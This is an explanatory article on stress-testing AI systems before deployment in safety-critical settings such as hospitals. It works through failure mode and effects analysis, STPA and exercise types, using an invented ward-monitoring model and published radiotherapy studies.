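# Failure-Mode Stress Testing of AI Systems Before Deployment in Safety-Critical Settings

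## What is failure-mode stress testing, and what does it test?

Failure-mode stress testing is the practice of working out, before an AI system goes into service, what will happen when it fails. A team picks specific ways the system could go wrong, supposes that one of them has happened, and follows the consequences through the equipment, the procedures and the people around it. The team asks who would notice, whom they would tell, whether anyone could stop the system, and how the work would go on without it. The name covers several methods with separate histories. Most come from military engineering, aviation and emergency planning, and are decades older than the AI systems teams now apply them to.

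*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, uses "safety-critical" for engineered systems whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Flight controls, ventilators and power grids are examples. The report argues that such systems need more than an accurate model. The best image classifier it cites labelled 97.0 percent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system that includes an algorithm is an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is thirty million times higher, but this ratio is only rough because the classifier's figure counts errors per picture and safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour. The difference is still large enough to support the report's conclusion that engineers have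 to design systems that stay safe even though one component is wrong fairly often. They can add a different kind of sensor or a fault detector, or have something else take over when the component reports high uncertainty.

Stress testing differs from two better-known kinds of test, benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark measures how often a model answers correctly on a fixed set of tasks, while a stress test assumes the model has answered wrongly and examines what happens next. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes every red-team tester as an adversary who tries to make the model misbehave. A stress test can start from a failure that nobody provoked, such as a dead network cable.

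A benchmark score can also make an AI system seem safer or less safe than it would be in use. According to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a model that declines to answer on one run and answers on the next earns the same accuracy score as a model that behaves consistently, though the first is harder for staff to work with. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI with an imperfect score can still make a laboratory safer, provided that it errs on different occasions from the tired or inattentive people whose work it checks. Nobody can verify that condition by testing the AI alone. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes more generally that benchmarks are an unreliable basis for judging deployment, partly because they leave out the people and procedures on which safety depends.

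### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital with 200 ward patients plans to install a model that monitors them for deterioration. The hospital and its numbers are invented. Every 15 minutes, the model reads each patient's vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen) and computes a risk score from 0 to 100. When a score passes 70, the model pages the rapid-response nurse, a critical-care nurse whose job is to reach deteriorating ward patients before they collapse. One rapid-response nurse is on duty in each 12-hour shift and receives about 20 pages, 4 of them for patients who really are deteriorating. The nurse can go to the bedside, dismiss the page with a tap, or phone the on-call intensive-care doctor.

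The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. When it is down, ward staff score patients by hand on a paper chart every 4 hours, which takes about 5 minutes per patient. At night, 25 ward nurses look after 8 patients each, so each round of hand scoring takes a nurse about 40 minutes.

### Failures, hazards and what people do about them

A failure mode is a specific way a part or function can fail to do what it should. IEEE's *Failure Mode* gives the standard example of a capacitor, which can fail open, fail short or drift from its rated value, each with a different effect on the circuit. The hospital model might send no page for a deteriorating patient, send one 40 minutes late, or send one to the wrong ward.

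Some failure modes arise from how people use a model. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) classifies each exchange between a person and an AI system by whether the person is using the output as the designer intended, with the categories "use, misuse, abuse, disuse". A nurse who dismisses every page unread would be an example of disuse, and a ward that stops checking on patients because the model has not paged anyone would be an example of misuse. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

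A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm if conditions are bad. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear plant, where the release of radioactive material is a hazard because the plant's engineers can do something about it. The wind that might carry the material to a town is not a hazard in this sense, because it is part of the surroundings. In the hospital, the hazard is that a patient is deteriorating and nobody who could treat the patient knows. Several failure modes can lead to that hazard, but a hazard can also arise when no part has failed. The handbook describes a mild case involving automation other than AI. A rental company on the coast of Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices worked as their designers intended, but they disabled the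 cars aboard a ferry, because ferries move cars with their engines off. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

What happens after a failure depends on three behaviours. Escalation means passing a problem to a person or body with more authority or skill. Override means a person stops, corrects or replaces the system's action. Fallback is what the system and its staff do when the system cannot continue as intended.

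Escalation, override and fallback usually happen in that order. Suppose that at 02:00 a faulty update makes the hospital model misread breathing rates, and it starts sending pages for patients who are asleep and well. The rapid-response nurse visits two of them, finds nothing wrong, and calls the intensive-care doctor at 02:20 (escalation). The doctor agrees that the pages are false and switches the model off at 02:35 (override). The ward nurses find their paper charts and finish a first round of scoring at 03:15 (fallback). The hospital has been without reliable patient monitoring for an hour and a quarter. A stress test is largely meant to find out how long that gap would really be and which step would be likely to prolong it.

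The order can change. A nurse who dismisses a single page has overridden the model without escalating anything. In automated driving, the British standards body BSI lists a driver's failure to respond to a request to resume driving as one of the events that call for fallback, so an unanswered escalation can lead straight to the last stage.

All three may also fail to begin. For example, if the feed of oxygen readings freezes and the model keeps using the last values it received, scores stay flat, no pages go out, and the ward looks quiet. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) calls this an "undetectable failure", meaning one that the operator has no means of noticing. Any study of the response therefore has to begin with whether the failure is detected.

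In the same procedures, a "compensating provision" is an action that an operator can take to cancel or soften the effect of a failure. The hospital would list "ward staff score by hand" as one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a fallback which exists in a document but has no resources behind it is not a control. Human oversight counts as one only if people staff it, still know how to do the work without the AI, and practise often enough to stay able. To score by hand, the hospital would have to find forty minutes per nurse in the middle of the night. A system that can do the main task may also be unable to perform the fallback. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), a European glossary entry on automated driving, treats the two as distinct functions.

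### From paper to live drill

The methods differ mainly in how much of the real system takes part. The frozen oxygen feed can serve to compare them.

In a written analysis, a few analysts work through documents and diagrams. They may use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists failure modes in a table, or system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in how controllers and controlled processes interact. They record the frozen feed as an entry with its causes, its effect on patients and any way of noticing it. Each entry takes little work, so the analysts can cover hundreds of failures. For staff behaviour, they record only what the procedures require.

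*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes a tabletop exercise as a discussion in which a facilitator presents a scenario and questions the staff who would respond to it. Nobody touches equipment. At the hospital, the ward manager might say that the IT department would warn her of a frozen feed, while the IT department might say that it relies on the wards to report one. Finding that gap would make the exercise worthwhile, but the exercise would not show how long hand scoring takes, because nobody scores any patients.

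In a simulation, staff carry out their duties in a simulated setting, which Grance and colleagues call a functional exercise. The nurses might watch a training copy of the system, with fictional patients whose oxygen readings have frozen, while an observer could time how long the nurses take to suspect a problem.

In a live drill, the hospital might shut the model off on one working ward at 02:00, with extra staff standing by, and count how many patients have a score calculated by hand by 03:00. Definitions vary between sources. The US government's exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), defines a "drill" as a check of a single function, while a "full-scale exercise" often involves several organisations and moves real people and resources in real time. Grance and colleagues use "test" only for trials of the equipment itself, such as cutting the power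 to a system.

*Continuum of Exercises*, from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, shows that planning and training time increases from seminars to full-scale exercises. In a hospital, more realistic exercises also carry more risk, because a live drill withdraws a safeguard from real patients. A team can therefore test only a handful of failures realistically, and it has to use the less demanding methods to help choose them. The exercise doctrine recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises on common priorities, though it does not require a strict sequence. Hospitals have a starting point, because CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill* already describes the same types of exercises for general emergencies.

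### What learned components change

Most of these methods were developed for machines whose parts break. The Department of Defense excluded software from its 1980 procedures. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) observes that traditional hazard analysis worked best on systems that behaved mostly deterministically, had stable objectives and did not learn. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote, and it causes several problems for the older methods.

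First, a learned component has no complete specification. A brake valve comes with a document that states what it must do, and an analyst can treat any departure from the document as a failure. The specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, and since nobody can collect an example of every possible input, the National Academies committee concludes that it "will always be incomplete". When an input lies between two known cases, engineers rely on the answer falling between the two known answers, but some algorithms do not behave that way. A patient may arrive in the hospital with a combination of readings that appears nowhere in the training data, and no document gives the correct score. This makes failure modes hard to define, because the definition assumes that someone knows what the part should do. The team can still set its own limit, for instance that a page must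 go out within 30 minutes of a given drop in blood oxygen, but it has to write that limit for the service as a whole because the model does not come with one.

A model's errors also depend on its input, not on wear. Pumps wear out at different times, so a second pump will probably be running when the first one stops. A model is wrong about particular kinds of case from the day it is installed, and an identical copy will tend to be wrong about the same ones. The committee lists several reasons, including gaps in the data, mistakes in the labels, and the tendency of training to improve accuracy on common cases while sacrificing it on rare ones. Another is accidental correlation, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Leveson and Thomas note that the older arithmetic, which combines the failure probabilities of separate parts, assumes that failures occur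 at random, and that software does not satisfy this assumption. Some models do vary their output from run to run, but that randomness does not spread their errors evenly over patients. An average error rate of 2 percent could conceal a rate of 20 percent among patients on dialysis (invented figures again), and a team that stages tests only with typical patients would miss it.

Behaviour also shifts when the data change. The committee calls a mismatch between the training data and the data in service "distribution shift". It can happen when the training data cover some conditions thinly or come from simulations. It can also happen when rare cases become common. For example, developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital, and another hospital installs it for a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. The error rate goes up even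 though nobody has changed the model.

The committee wants systems that encounter new situations in normal use to have an "outer loop", in which engineers detect what is new, collect data on it and retrain the model. That seems right, but each retrained component makes somewhat different errors, so staff who rehearsed with last year's version may have practised for failures that the new one no longer has.

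The committee described the field as of the end of 2024, focusing more on cars, medical robots and power grids than on chatbots. Models have become far more capable since then. Better accuracy reduces errors, but it does not supply the missing specification. The committee recognized that general-purpose models are harder to handle in one respect, because their range of use is so broad that engineers struggle to define its limits.

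That boundary matters for fallback because something has to trigger it. An automated car that may drive only on freeways, by day and in good weather, needs a detector for fog and failing light, and if the detector is a learned component, it will sometimes be wrong too. Engineers can measure its error rate on cases they have collected. That rate holds only if those cases resemble the ones the detector will meet in use, and the committee found that nobody can check this before deployment. The hospital model has no such detector. If the wards are full and a 12-year-old spends the night among adults, the model will score the child like any other patient, and staff will switch to hand scoring only if a nurse happens to know that the training data contained no children.

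## How does a failure mode and effects analysis work on an AI system?

Each row in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table describes one way a function can fail, with its causes and effects, three ratings, and any action the team plans to take. The US military developed the method in the late 1940s, according to *The Best FMEA Templates to Detect and Fix Potential Issues*, a guide from the software company ClickUp. Under the military standard, analysts class each failure by severity, and in a further task by severity and probability together, according to PTC's *fmea templates*. Aerospace companies and carmakers use FMEA widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber note in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012). Much of the evidence on AI comes from radiotherapy, where departments already used FMEA and now have AI systems that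 plan treatments.

### Filling in the table

The team first chooses the scope, which should run from the vital signs to the treated patient and include the paper charts. An analysis of the model alone would end when a page goes out, and most failures in escalation, override and fallback happen after that. The team needs people who know each part of this process: a ward nurse, the rapid-response nurse, an intensive-care doctor, someone from IT and someone who understands the model.

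They then list the functions in order: read the vital signs, compute a score, page the nurse, respond to the page, and switch to hand scoring when the model is down. For each function they list the ways it could fail, which is easier with a set of prompts. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) gives the seven prompts from the FMEA handbook shared by the American and German car industries: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed function. For the hospital's paging function, "no function" is a missing page, "delayed function" is a page that comes 40 minutes late, and "unintended function" is a page for a patient who is asleep and well.

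Campean and colleagues adapted the prompts to AI components in a case study of a cruise control that reads traffic signs. They added "early function" and found that "degraded" and "exceeding" lose their separate meaning when the output is a category, because a sign reader can only report the wrong sign, not read "50" too strongly.

Analysts have to judge how finely to divide the work, and their choice affects the results. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, analysed lung radiotherapy at a UK cancer centre and listed 36 failures in about 30 hours of staff time. They cite another radiotherapy team that listed 409 and spent 258 hours. One of their own listed failures was a doctor outlining the tumour wrongly, which they had scored as a gross error that colleagues would probably spot. When they assumed a subtler error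 instead, the score doubled, because the error was less harmful but more frequent and harder to notice. A team analysing an AI model should expect the same effect, since a slightly wrong risk score looks much like a correct one.

For each failure, the team identifies the causes and effects. An effect in one row of the table is often a cause in another. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) gives an example table for a hospital scan that an AI system processes before a doctor interprets it. There, "faulty AI output" is the effect of an unreliable model and, a few rows later, a cause of the doctor's misreading.

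The next step is to rate each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity (S) runs from no effect to catastrophe. Occurrence (O), on the radiotherapy scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, runs from failures in under 0.01 percent of cases to failures in over 5 percent. A higher detection (D) rating means that the failure is more likely to go undetected. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops*, give a check by a second person a 7, assuming that it misses one failure in ten. The risk priority number is the product S × O × D, which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

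Four rows for the hospital might look like this. The ratings are as fictional as the hospital.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page for a deteriorating patient | Oxygen feed freezes and the model reuses old readings | Score stays flat and the ward assumes the patient is stable | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Nurse dismisses a true page unread | Four pages in five are false | Nobody goes to the bedside | 9 | 9 | 7 | 567 |
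| Ward does not start hand scoring after a switch-off | Nobody has the job of telling the wards, and a round takes each nurse 40 minutes | Patients go without scores, perhaps until morning | 8 | 10 | 4 | 320 |
| Page shows the wrong bed | Bed list is out of date | Nurse finds a well patient and phones the ward | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

A missed page and a dismissed page leave the patient in the same danger, but the dismissed page is easier to detect because a score above 70 is still on the ward's screen. A frozen feed leaves a normal score there, which reassures people. The occurrence rating of 9 in the dismissal row means that the team expects 2 to 5 percent of true pages to be dismissed. The hospital has about 8 true pages a day, so the team is predicting between one and three such dismissals a week. That is a guess about how a tired person behaves, and guesses about human behavior can be badly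 wrong, as Boeing's were about the pilots of the 737 MAX.

For the row on hand scoring, the difficulty is deciding what to count. Suppose the hospital switches the model off four times a year, and the wards fail to start hand scoring one time in ten. That is 10 percent of switch-offs, which gets a rating of 10, but only about 0.1 percent of nights. Counting by night would move this row and every other row about fallback towards the bottom of the table, because staff rarely need a fallback. Counting by switch-off makes more sense in a stress test, because the test assumes that the model is already down.

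The team then addresses the failure in each row and rates the row again. The software could page the intensive-care doctor if a score is still above 70 after 15 minutes, which might lower the detection rating for the dismissed page from 7 to 3 and the product from 567 to 243. An alarm for any oxygen reading that has not changed in half an hour might lower the frozen feed's product from 243 to 54. Nurses could score their two sickest patients first, which takes 10 minutes instead of 40, and a named person could phone the wards. Together these might lower the occurrence rating from 10 to 6 and the product from 320 to 192. Severity stays the same in all three rows because an untreated patient is just as ill as before. Each remedy also needs its own rows. For example, the repeat page may wake the doctor for some of the 16 false pages in every shift.

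*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* applies the same sequence to the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI system that developers at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas built to outline tumours and organs on a scan and produce a radiotherapy plan. The highest-rated failure was a misplaced isocentre (the point at which the beams aim). Its ratings were 9 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 504. A physician's failure to review the plan thoroughly scored 300. The analysts then rated the failures again with a quality-assurance programme in place, and the scores fell.

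Lower risk scores are weak evidence that a system is safer, because the people who choose a remedy usually also rate its success. Shebl and colleagues warn that a team can end up trying to lower the numbers instead of making patients safer.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

The three ratings are ranks, so their product has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. On the occurrence scale, a failure rated 10 happens more than 500 times as often as one rated 1, but the multiplication gives it only ten times the weight.

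Ratings of 10, 2 and 5 multiply to 100, and so do ratings of 4, 5 and 5. At the hospital, the first set might describe an update that drops a whole ward from monitoring, which is rare but could kill someone. The second might describe a slow network that delays pages by a few minutes. Few people would think these equally urgent. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles, point out that the 1,000 possible combinations yield only 120 distinct products. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways.

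A one-point disagreement over a rating also changes the product by an amount that depends on the other two ratings. Severity, occurrence and detection ratings of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product and only 24 to the second.

These quirks changed the priorities in Gilmore and Rowbottom's analysis. Calling the wrong patient for treatment got 10 for severity and 2 for each of the other ratings, so its product was 40 and it ranked 31st of 36 failures. A position error of under 5 millimetres in a single session scored 252 and came fourth. Instead of multiplying the ratings, they recommend subtracting 1 from each, so that a 10 fits into one digit, and writing the results side by side with severity first. Calling the wrong patient then scores 911 and the small position error 386. Only four failures were in the top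 ten under both rankings.

In the hospital table, the three-digit code would put the frozen feed (828) above the failed switch to hand scoring (793), reversing their order. The new order seems right to anyone who fears silent failures most. But sorting by the code ranks failures almost entirely by severity. A failure rated 9, 1 and 1 for severity, occurrence and detection gets the code 800 and outranks one rated 8, 10 and 10, which gets 799, even though the second failure happens constantly and nobody notices it.

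In response, the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the risk priority number with Action Priority tables, in which a team looks up its combination of ratings to find a high, medium or low priority. Severity carries the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. The priorities were assigned by judgement, so 10-2-5 and 4-5-5 can receive different priorities even though both multiply to 100. This addresses the objection about arithmetic, but two teams can still choose different ratings for the same failure.

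### Failures in making the model

The column for causes is harder to fill in for a learned component. Mercolli and colleagues gave three causes for a wrong prediction by the model: hardware failure, with a product of 5; improper input, with 30; and a "non-robust model", with 240. The 240 is largely due to a detection rating of 10, which they chose because a clinic that knows nothing about a model's reliability has to assume the worst. They therefore want vendors to share their own risk analyses. The high rating is prudent, but a hospital cannot fix a "non-robust model" the way it replaces a cable, because the underlying causes are in the data and the training.

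Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, move the analysis to that earlier stage. Most of them work at Torc, a developer of self-driving vehicles. They treat making a model as a production process and apply the version of FMEA that factories use on their own processes. The first five of their eleven steps are collecting requests for data, then collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing the data. In the other six, engineers train, tune and analyse the model, deploy it, validate it, and analyse feedback from its use. Torc's *ML FMEA Transcript* (2025), a recorded presentation of the method, explains that the motive is the opacity of machine-learning models, which undermines traditional safety analysis. The company has released the template as open source.

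The template comes with several columns already filled in. In one row for the preprocessing step, the prompt is "Missing" and the failure mode is insufficient data preprocessing. The cause is poor handling of missing values, which can introduce biases, and the recommended practice is to standardise data cleaning. The team adds its own ratings, an action and the name of the person responsible for it.

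That row could reveal a serious mistake in the hospital model. Suppose the developers had filled gaps in the training data by repeating each patient's last oxygen reading. The model would have learned from thousands of records that a flat oxygen line is normal, so it would keep giving low scores when the feed froze. An analysis of the ward alone would attribute those scores to the feed rather than to the training data.

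The rows for deployment concern override and fallback. One lists the lack of a way to return to an earlier software version, with a rollback feature as the remedy. Such a feature would have helped the hospital on the night when a faulty update sent nurses to patients who were well. The advice in another row is not to let a model keep learning after deployment, because nobody has tested what it learns.

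Some of the template's recommended measures only loosely match the failures they are paired with. For inadequate feature engineering (a poor choice of the model's input variables), it recommends documenting every transformation of the data, which helps engineers find the mistake later but does not correct it. The template also has no row for a nurse who dismisses a page, so a hospital would need to use it alongside an ordinary failure mode and effects table. Schmitt and colleagues present the template as one part of a wider safety case, and they did not yet have a worked application.

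In *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues describe how they changed the method after it was applied to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. They added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before anyone requests data. They also added a step for constructing the ground truth (the answers that training treats as correct) or, where a model learns by reward, the reward signal. Finally, they wrote their own criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the usual ones had proved ambiguous for development work. For example, if the training data contain no children, that failure has happened once but affects every child the model scores, so its occurrence could be rated 1 or 10.

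The ground-truth step can catch labeling errors that checks on the data's format and completeness would miss. For example, if the hospital's developers had counted patients as deteriorating only when staff moved them to intensive care, patients who deteriorated but could not be moved because intensive care was full would have been labeled as not deteriorating.

### What agents add

An FMEA starts from a fixed list of functions, which an AI agent lacks because it plans a series of steps and carries them out with software tools. One alternative is to work from records of what agents have done. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) takes this approach with groups of AI agents that work together on medical questions. Reviewers receive the question, the correct answer, the group's final response and the complete log of the collaboration. They check the log against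 a codebook of known failure modes, tally each one they find, and mark any others as a "novel failure mode". Three medical experts worked independently so that the researchers could measure how far they agreed. Reviewers need the log because agents can agree on a wrong answer, and the final response does not show how they reached agreement.

If the hospital replaced the model with an agent that could read records, order blood tests and send pages, its table would need more rows for failures in planning and tool use. In a planning failure, the agent might order a test, wait 50 minutes for the result, and only then page the nurse, so the page would be late even though each step was defensible. In a tool-use failure, it might get an error message from the ordering system and carry on as though the laboratory had the sample.

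The severity ratings would change too. Mercolli and colleagues rated a system that could only advise, so a doctor always decided whether to act on its output. In some rows, an agent allowed to silence an alarm or cancel a test would act without that doctor's review. Nobody can list every plan an agent might make, but the hospital can list every tool and permission it has given the agent and write rows for the misuse of each.

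### Do teams agree, and do their tables match what happens?

In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited two multidisciplinary teams from two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. The teams worked in parallel, each analysing how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The study involved no AI, but it tested the method directly because both teams analysed the same process. They described the process in much the same steps and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Their ratings also differed markedly, so the teams would have spent money on different problems.

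The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. If the teams had searched independently and every failure had been equally easy to think of, 17 shared items on two lists of 50 would imply about 147 failures in all. The two lists together contained 83. Both teams tend to find the obvious failures, which makes the estimate too low. Counting one failure as two because the teams described it differently makes the estimate too high. Even so, a single team's list was probably far from complete.

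Teams that list similar failures can still score them differently. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two teams of pharmacists at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital analyse how they dispensed medicines. The teams had a similar make-up and the same facilitator, and their lists overlapped more than the English ones. Yet one team scored the failure of a pharmacist copying the wrong dose onto a label at 36, and the other scored it at 6, on a scale that runs to 100.

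Individuals also rate the same failure differently. When Gilmore and Rowbottom's colleagues rated 34 failures separately, their ratings for half of the failures were more than 5 points apart on at least one of the three scales. Discussion showed that they often had different events in mind; one person might be thinking of a rare disaster and another of a frequent nuisance. A hospital that only averaged the ratings would lose this information. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different ways of combining individual ratings can produce different priorities. They favour discussion until the team agrees, because it reveals why the ratings differ.

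Three comparisons with incident reports, again not involving AI, give similar results. In the English trust, 22 reported incidents with the two antibiotics fell within the scope of the analysis, and 9 were of kinds that neither team had listed. Gilmore and Rowbottom found 38 incidents over two years, 13 of which their team had not foreseen. They cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which an FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents. Across the three comparisons, the analyses missed 35 of 93 incidents, or 38 percent.

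Many of the missed incidents involved staff doing something late or not at all. Seven of the nine in the English trust were omitted doses, and the unforeseen radiotherapy incidents included six delays and two occasions when staff did not take a required image. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their discussion had concentrated on wrong actions, and they suggest asking, for every step, what ensures that someone performs it at all. That advice suits the hospital well, since a page that never comes and a chart that nobody fills in are both omissions.

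Incident reports are a poor check on these tables, though. Staff report only a small share of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which spontaneous reports picked up 1 percent of prescribing errors. The antibiotic teams expected most of their failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year, and either group could be right. A few dozen mostly harmless incidents also can't show whether a table has missed a rare but fatal failure.

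It is also unclear whether the omissions matter much. The failures that Gilmore and Rowbottom's team missed were mild, but Kornek and colleagues found otherwise in a German radiotherapy department where staff could report any problem through a terminal linked to the FMEA. Over 15 months, the reports added 16 failure modes to the initial 23, and the new ones had risk priority numbers similar to the old. With so few failure modes, a real difference could easily go undetected, but the highest-scoring addition, a duplicate record for an existing patient, was not minor, with a risk priority number of 320.

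One of those 16 additions involved AI. A deep-learning model used for research could outline healthy tissue as a tumour, for instance by marking a metastasis that doctors had already treated. This failure was added to the original analysis only after the reporting system was running. A single row from a study of a whole department is little evidence of how well FMEA predicts the failures of AI systems in general.

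Several teams have analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant in turn. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, report that a study of one type of treatment plan listed 68 failures and a later study of the whole workflow listed 290, of which 126 were unique to automation. They then used four language models, since overtaken by stronger ones, to look for more failures, and got 190 suggestions. Experts removed duplicates and vague or irrelevant suggestions, and kept 79 that were in neither earlier analysis.

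The three highest-rated additions all concerned people. The highest, at 360 (8 × 5 × 9), was users skipping the quality check because they assume that the software or a colleague has already done it. The second, at 256, was staff silently leaving responsibility to others, and the third, at 192, was a clinic not assigning anyone to check the outlines. Two groups of users in South Africa found these failures plausible but thought their own division of duties made them unlikely.

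The language models may have been more useful for suggesting failures than for rating them, since their ratings differed from the experts'. Their average severity was 7.3, compared with the experts' 4.1, and their average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36. Nair and colleagues take this as a reason for expert review, but they had no incident data to check either set of ratings against. Some of the experts also develop such models, which could make them more optimistic.

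A stronger check is to plant errors and see whether people catch them, since this tests the detection rating directly. The planner's developers have taken steps toward this. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) turns an FMEA of the planner into a 90-item checklist for the physicists who review its plans. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* examines whether reviewers catch errors in plans that the software produces from start to finish, where a wrong prescription the user enters can pass through every later step.

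In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues tested the planner at the points where a person has to act. After they corrected several weak points, people caught errors at a high rate in key steps. But they caught none at the step where users upload and approve the outlines of tumours and organs. The people doing that step were not the team members trained to check outlines. An FMEA table would have listed the step as a safeguard, and the FMEA team could easily have given it a reassuring rating for detection.

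## How are failures found that no single part causes?

Each row of an FMEA table starts with a function going wrong, so the table can't include accidents in which every function works as designed. Suppose a page brings the hospital's rapid-response nurse to a patient whose blood oxygen is falling. The nurse fits an oxygen mask and the reading recovers. The patient's next score is 62, below the paging threshold of 70, so no further page goes out. But the patient's pneumonia is getting worse, the rapid-response nurse has left for another bed, and the ward nurse sees only the low score. The model scored the readings correctly, the pager worked, and the mask was the right treatment, but the designers had never given the model data on which patients were receiving oxygen.

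An FMEA team might think of this, but the usual prompts would not lead them to it, because no function is missing, late or degraded. According to the *STPA Handbook*, studying parts one at a time is sound only if, among other conditions, the parts do not affect each other through feedback loops. The mask creates such a loop, because the nurse responds to the score and changes the oxygen reading, which the model then uses to compute its next score.

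NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, which had no AI, in a similar way. Its software was designed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled a touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour for the legs, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

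For learned components, Smith, Denney and Pai proposed the term "hazard contribution mode", which is wider than "failure mode" because it includes accurate outputs that lead to a hazard. As Gupta (2020) explains in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, they sort outputs by whether they are accurate and whether developers saw outputs of that kind during training and validation. A car that steers by lane markings may lose sight of some, pick up others and drive in the wrong lane while keeping a perfect distance from the markings it sees. An aircraft system that has learned to avoid collisions by turning left will eventually meet a pilot who follows the convention of turning right. Better training data and more testing can deal with behaviour that developers have already seen, but the system needs ways to detect and recover from other problems while it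 is running.

### The four stages of STPA

Analysts who use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treat safety as a control problem. They start with the harm and work back to the commands that could allow it.

Analysts first name the losses, which are the outcomes that nobody involved will accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital, the loss is a patient who dies or suffers lasting harm for lack of timely treatment. One hazard is that a patient is deteriorating and nobody who could treat them knows. Another is that a patient needs care and every nurse who could give it is busy. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that analysts can invert each hazard to get a constraint on the system. For example, when a patient is deteriorating, someone able to treat them must always know.

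Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It sends control actions to whatever it controls, receives feedback, and acts on a "process model", its current picture of the situation, which may be wrong. In the hospital, the AI model takes readings from patients, sends scores to the ward's screens and pages the rapid-response nurse, while the intensive-care doctor can switch the AI model off. Two arrows are missing from the diagram. The system doesn't notify the ward nurse when the rapid-response nurse dismisses a page, so the ward nurse sees a score of 78 and supposes that help is coming. It also doesn't notify the wards when the doctor switches the AI model off.

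Analysts often find missing feedback. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a Google system whose control structure had only four boxes. The analysts saw immediately that one controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions. Holthaus observes that most software developers design the path for commands thoughtfully but spend less time on the path for feedback.

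In the third stage, the analysts go through every control action and ask when it would be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways: nobody gives the command when it is needed; someone gives it when it does harm; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or goes on too long. The examples below apply these to two control actions in the hospital, and assume that dismissing a page also silences pages about that patient for two hours, so that the model can't page the nurse about the same person every 15 minutes.

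| How the action is unsafe | Nurse dismisses page | Ward switches to manual scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Nurse leaves false pages open, and a new true page is hard to spot among them | Model is off and the ward does not start scoring |
| Given when harmful | Nurse dismisses the page of a patient who is deteriorating | All 25 nurses begin a 40-minute round while the model is working and several patients need care |
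| Wrong time or order | Nurse dismisses the page on the way to the bedside, and then an emergency elsewhere intervenes | Ward starts only after the model is off, which leaves a gap until the first round ends |
| Too long or too short | Patient is well at 01:00, when the nurse dismisses the page, and deteriorates at 01:30 during the silence | Ward stops scoring when the screen comes back on, before the model has fresh readings for everyone |

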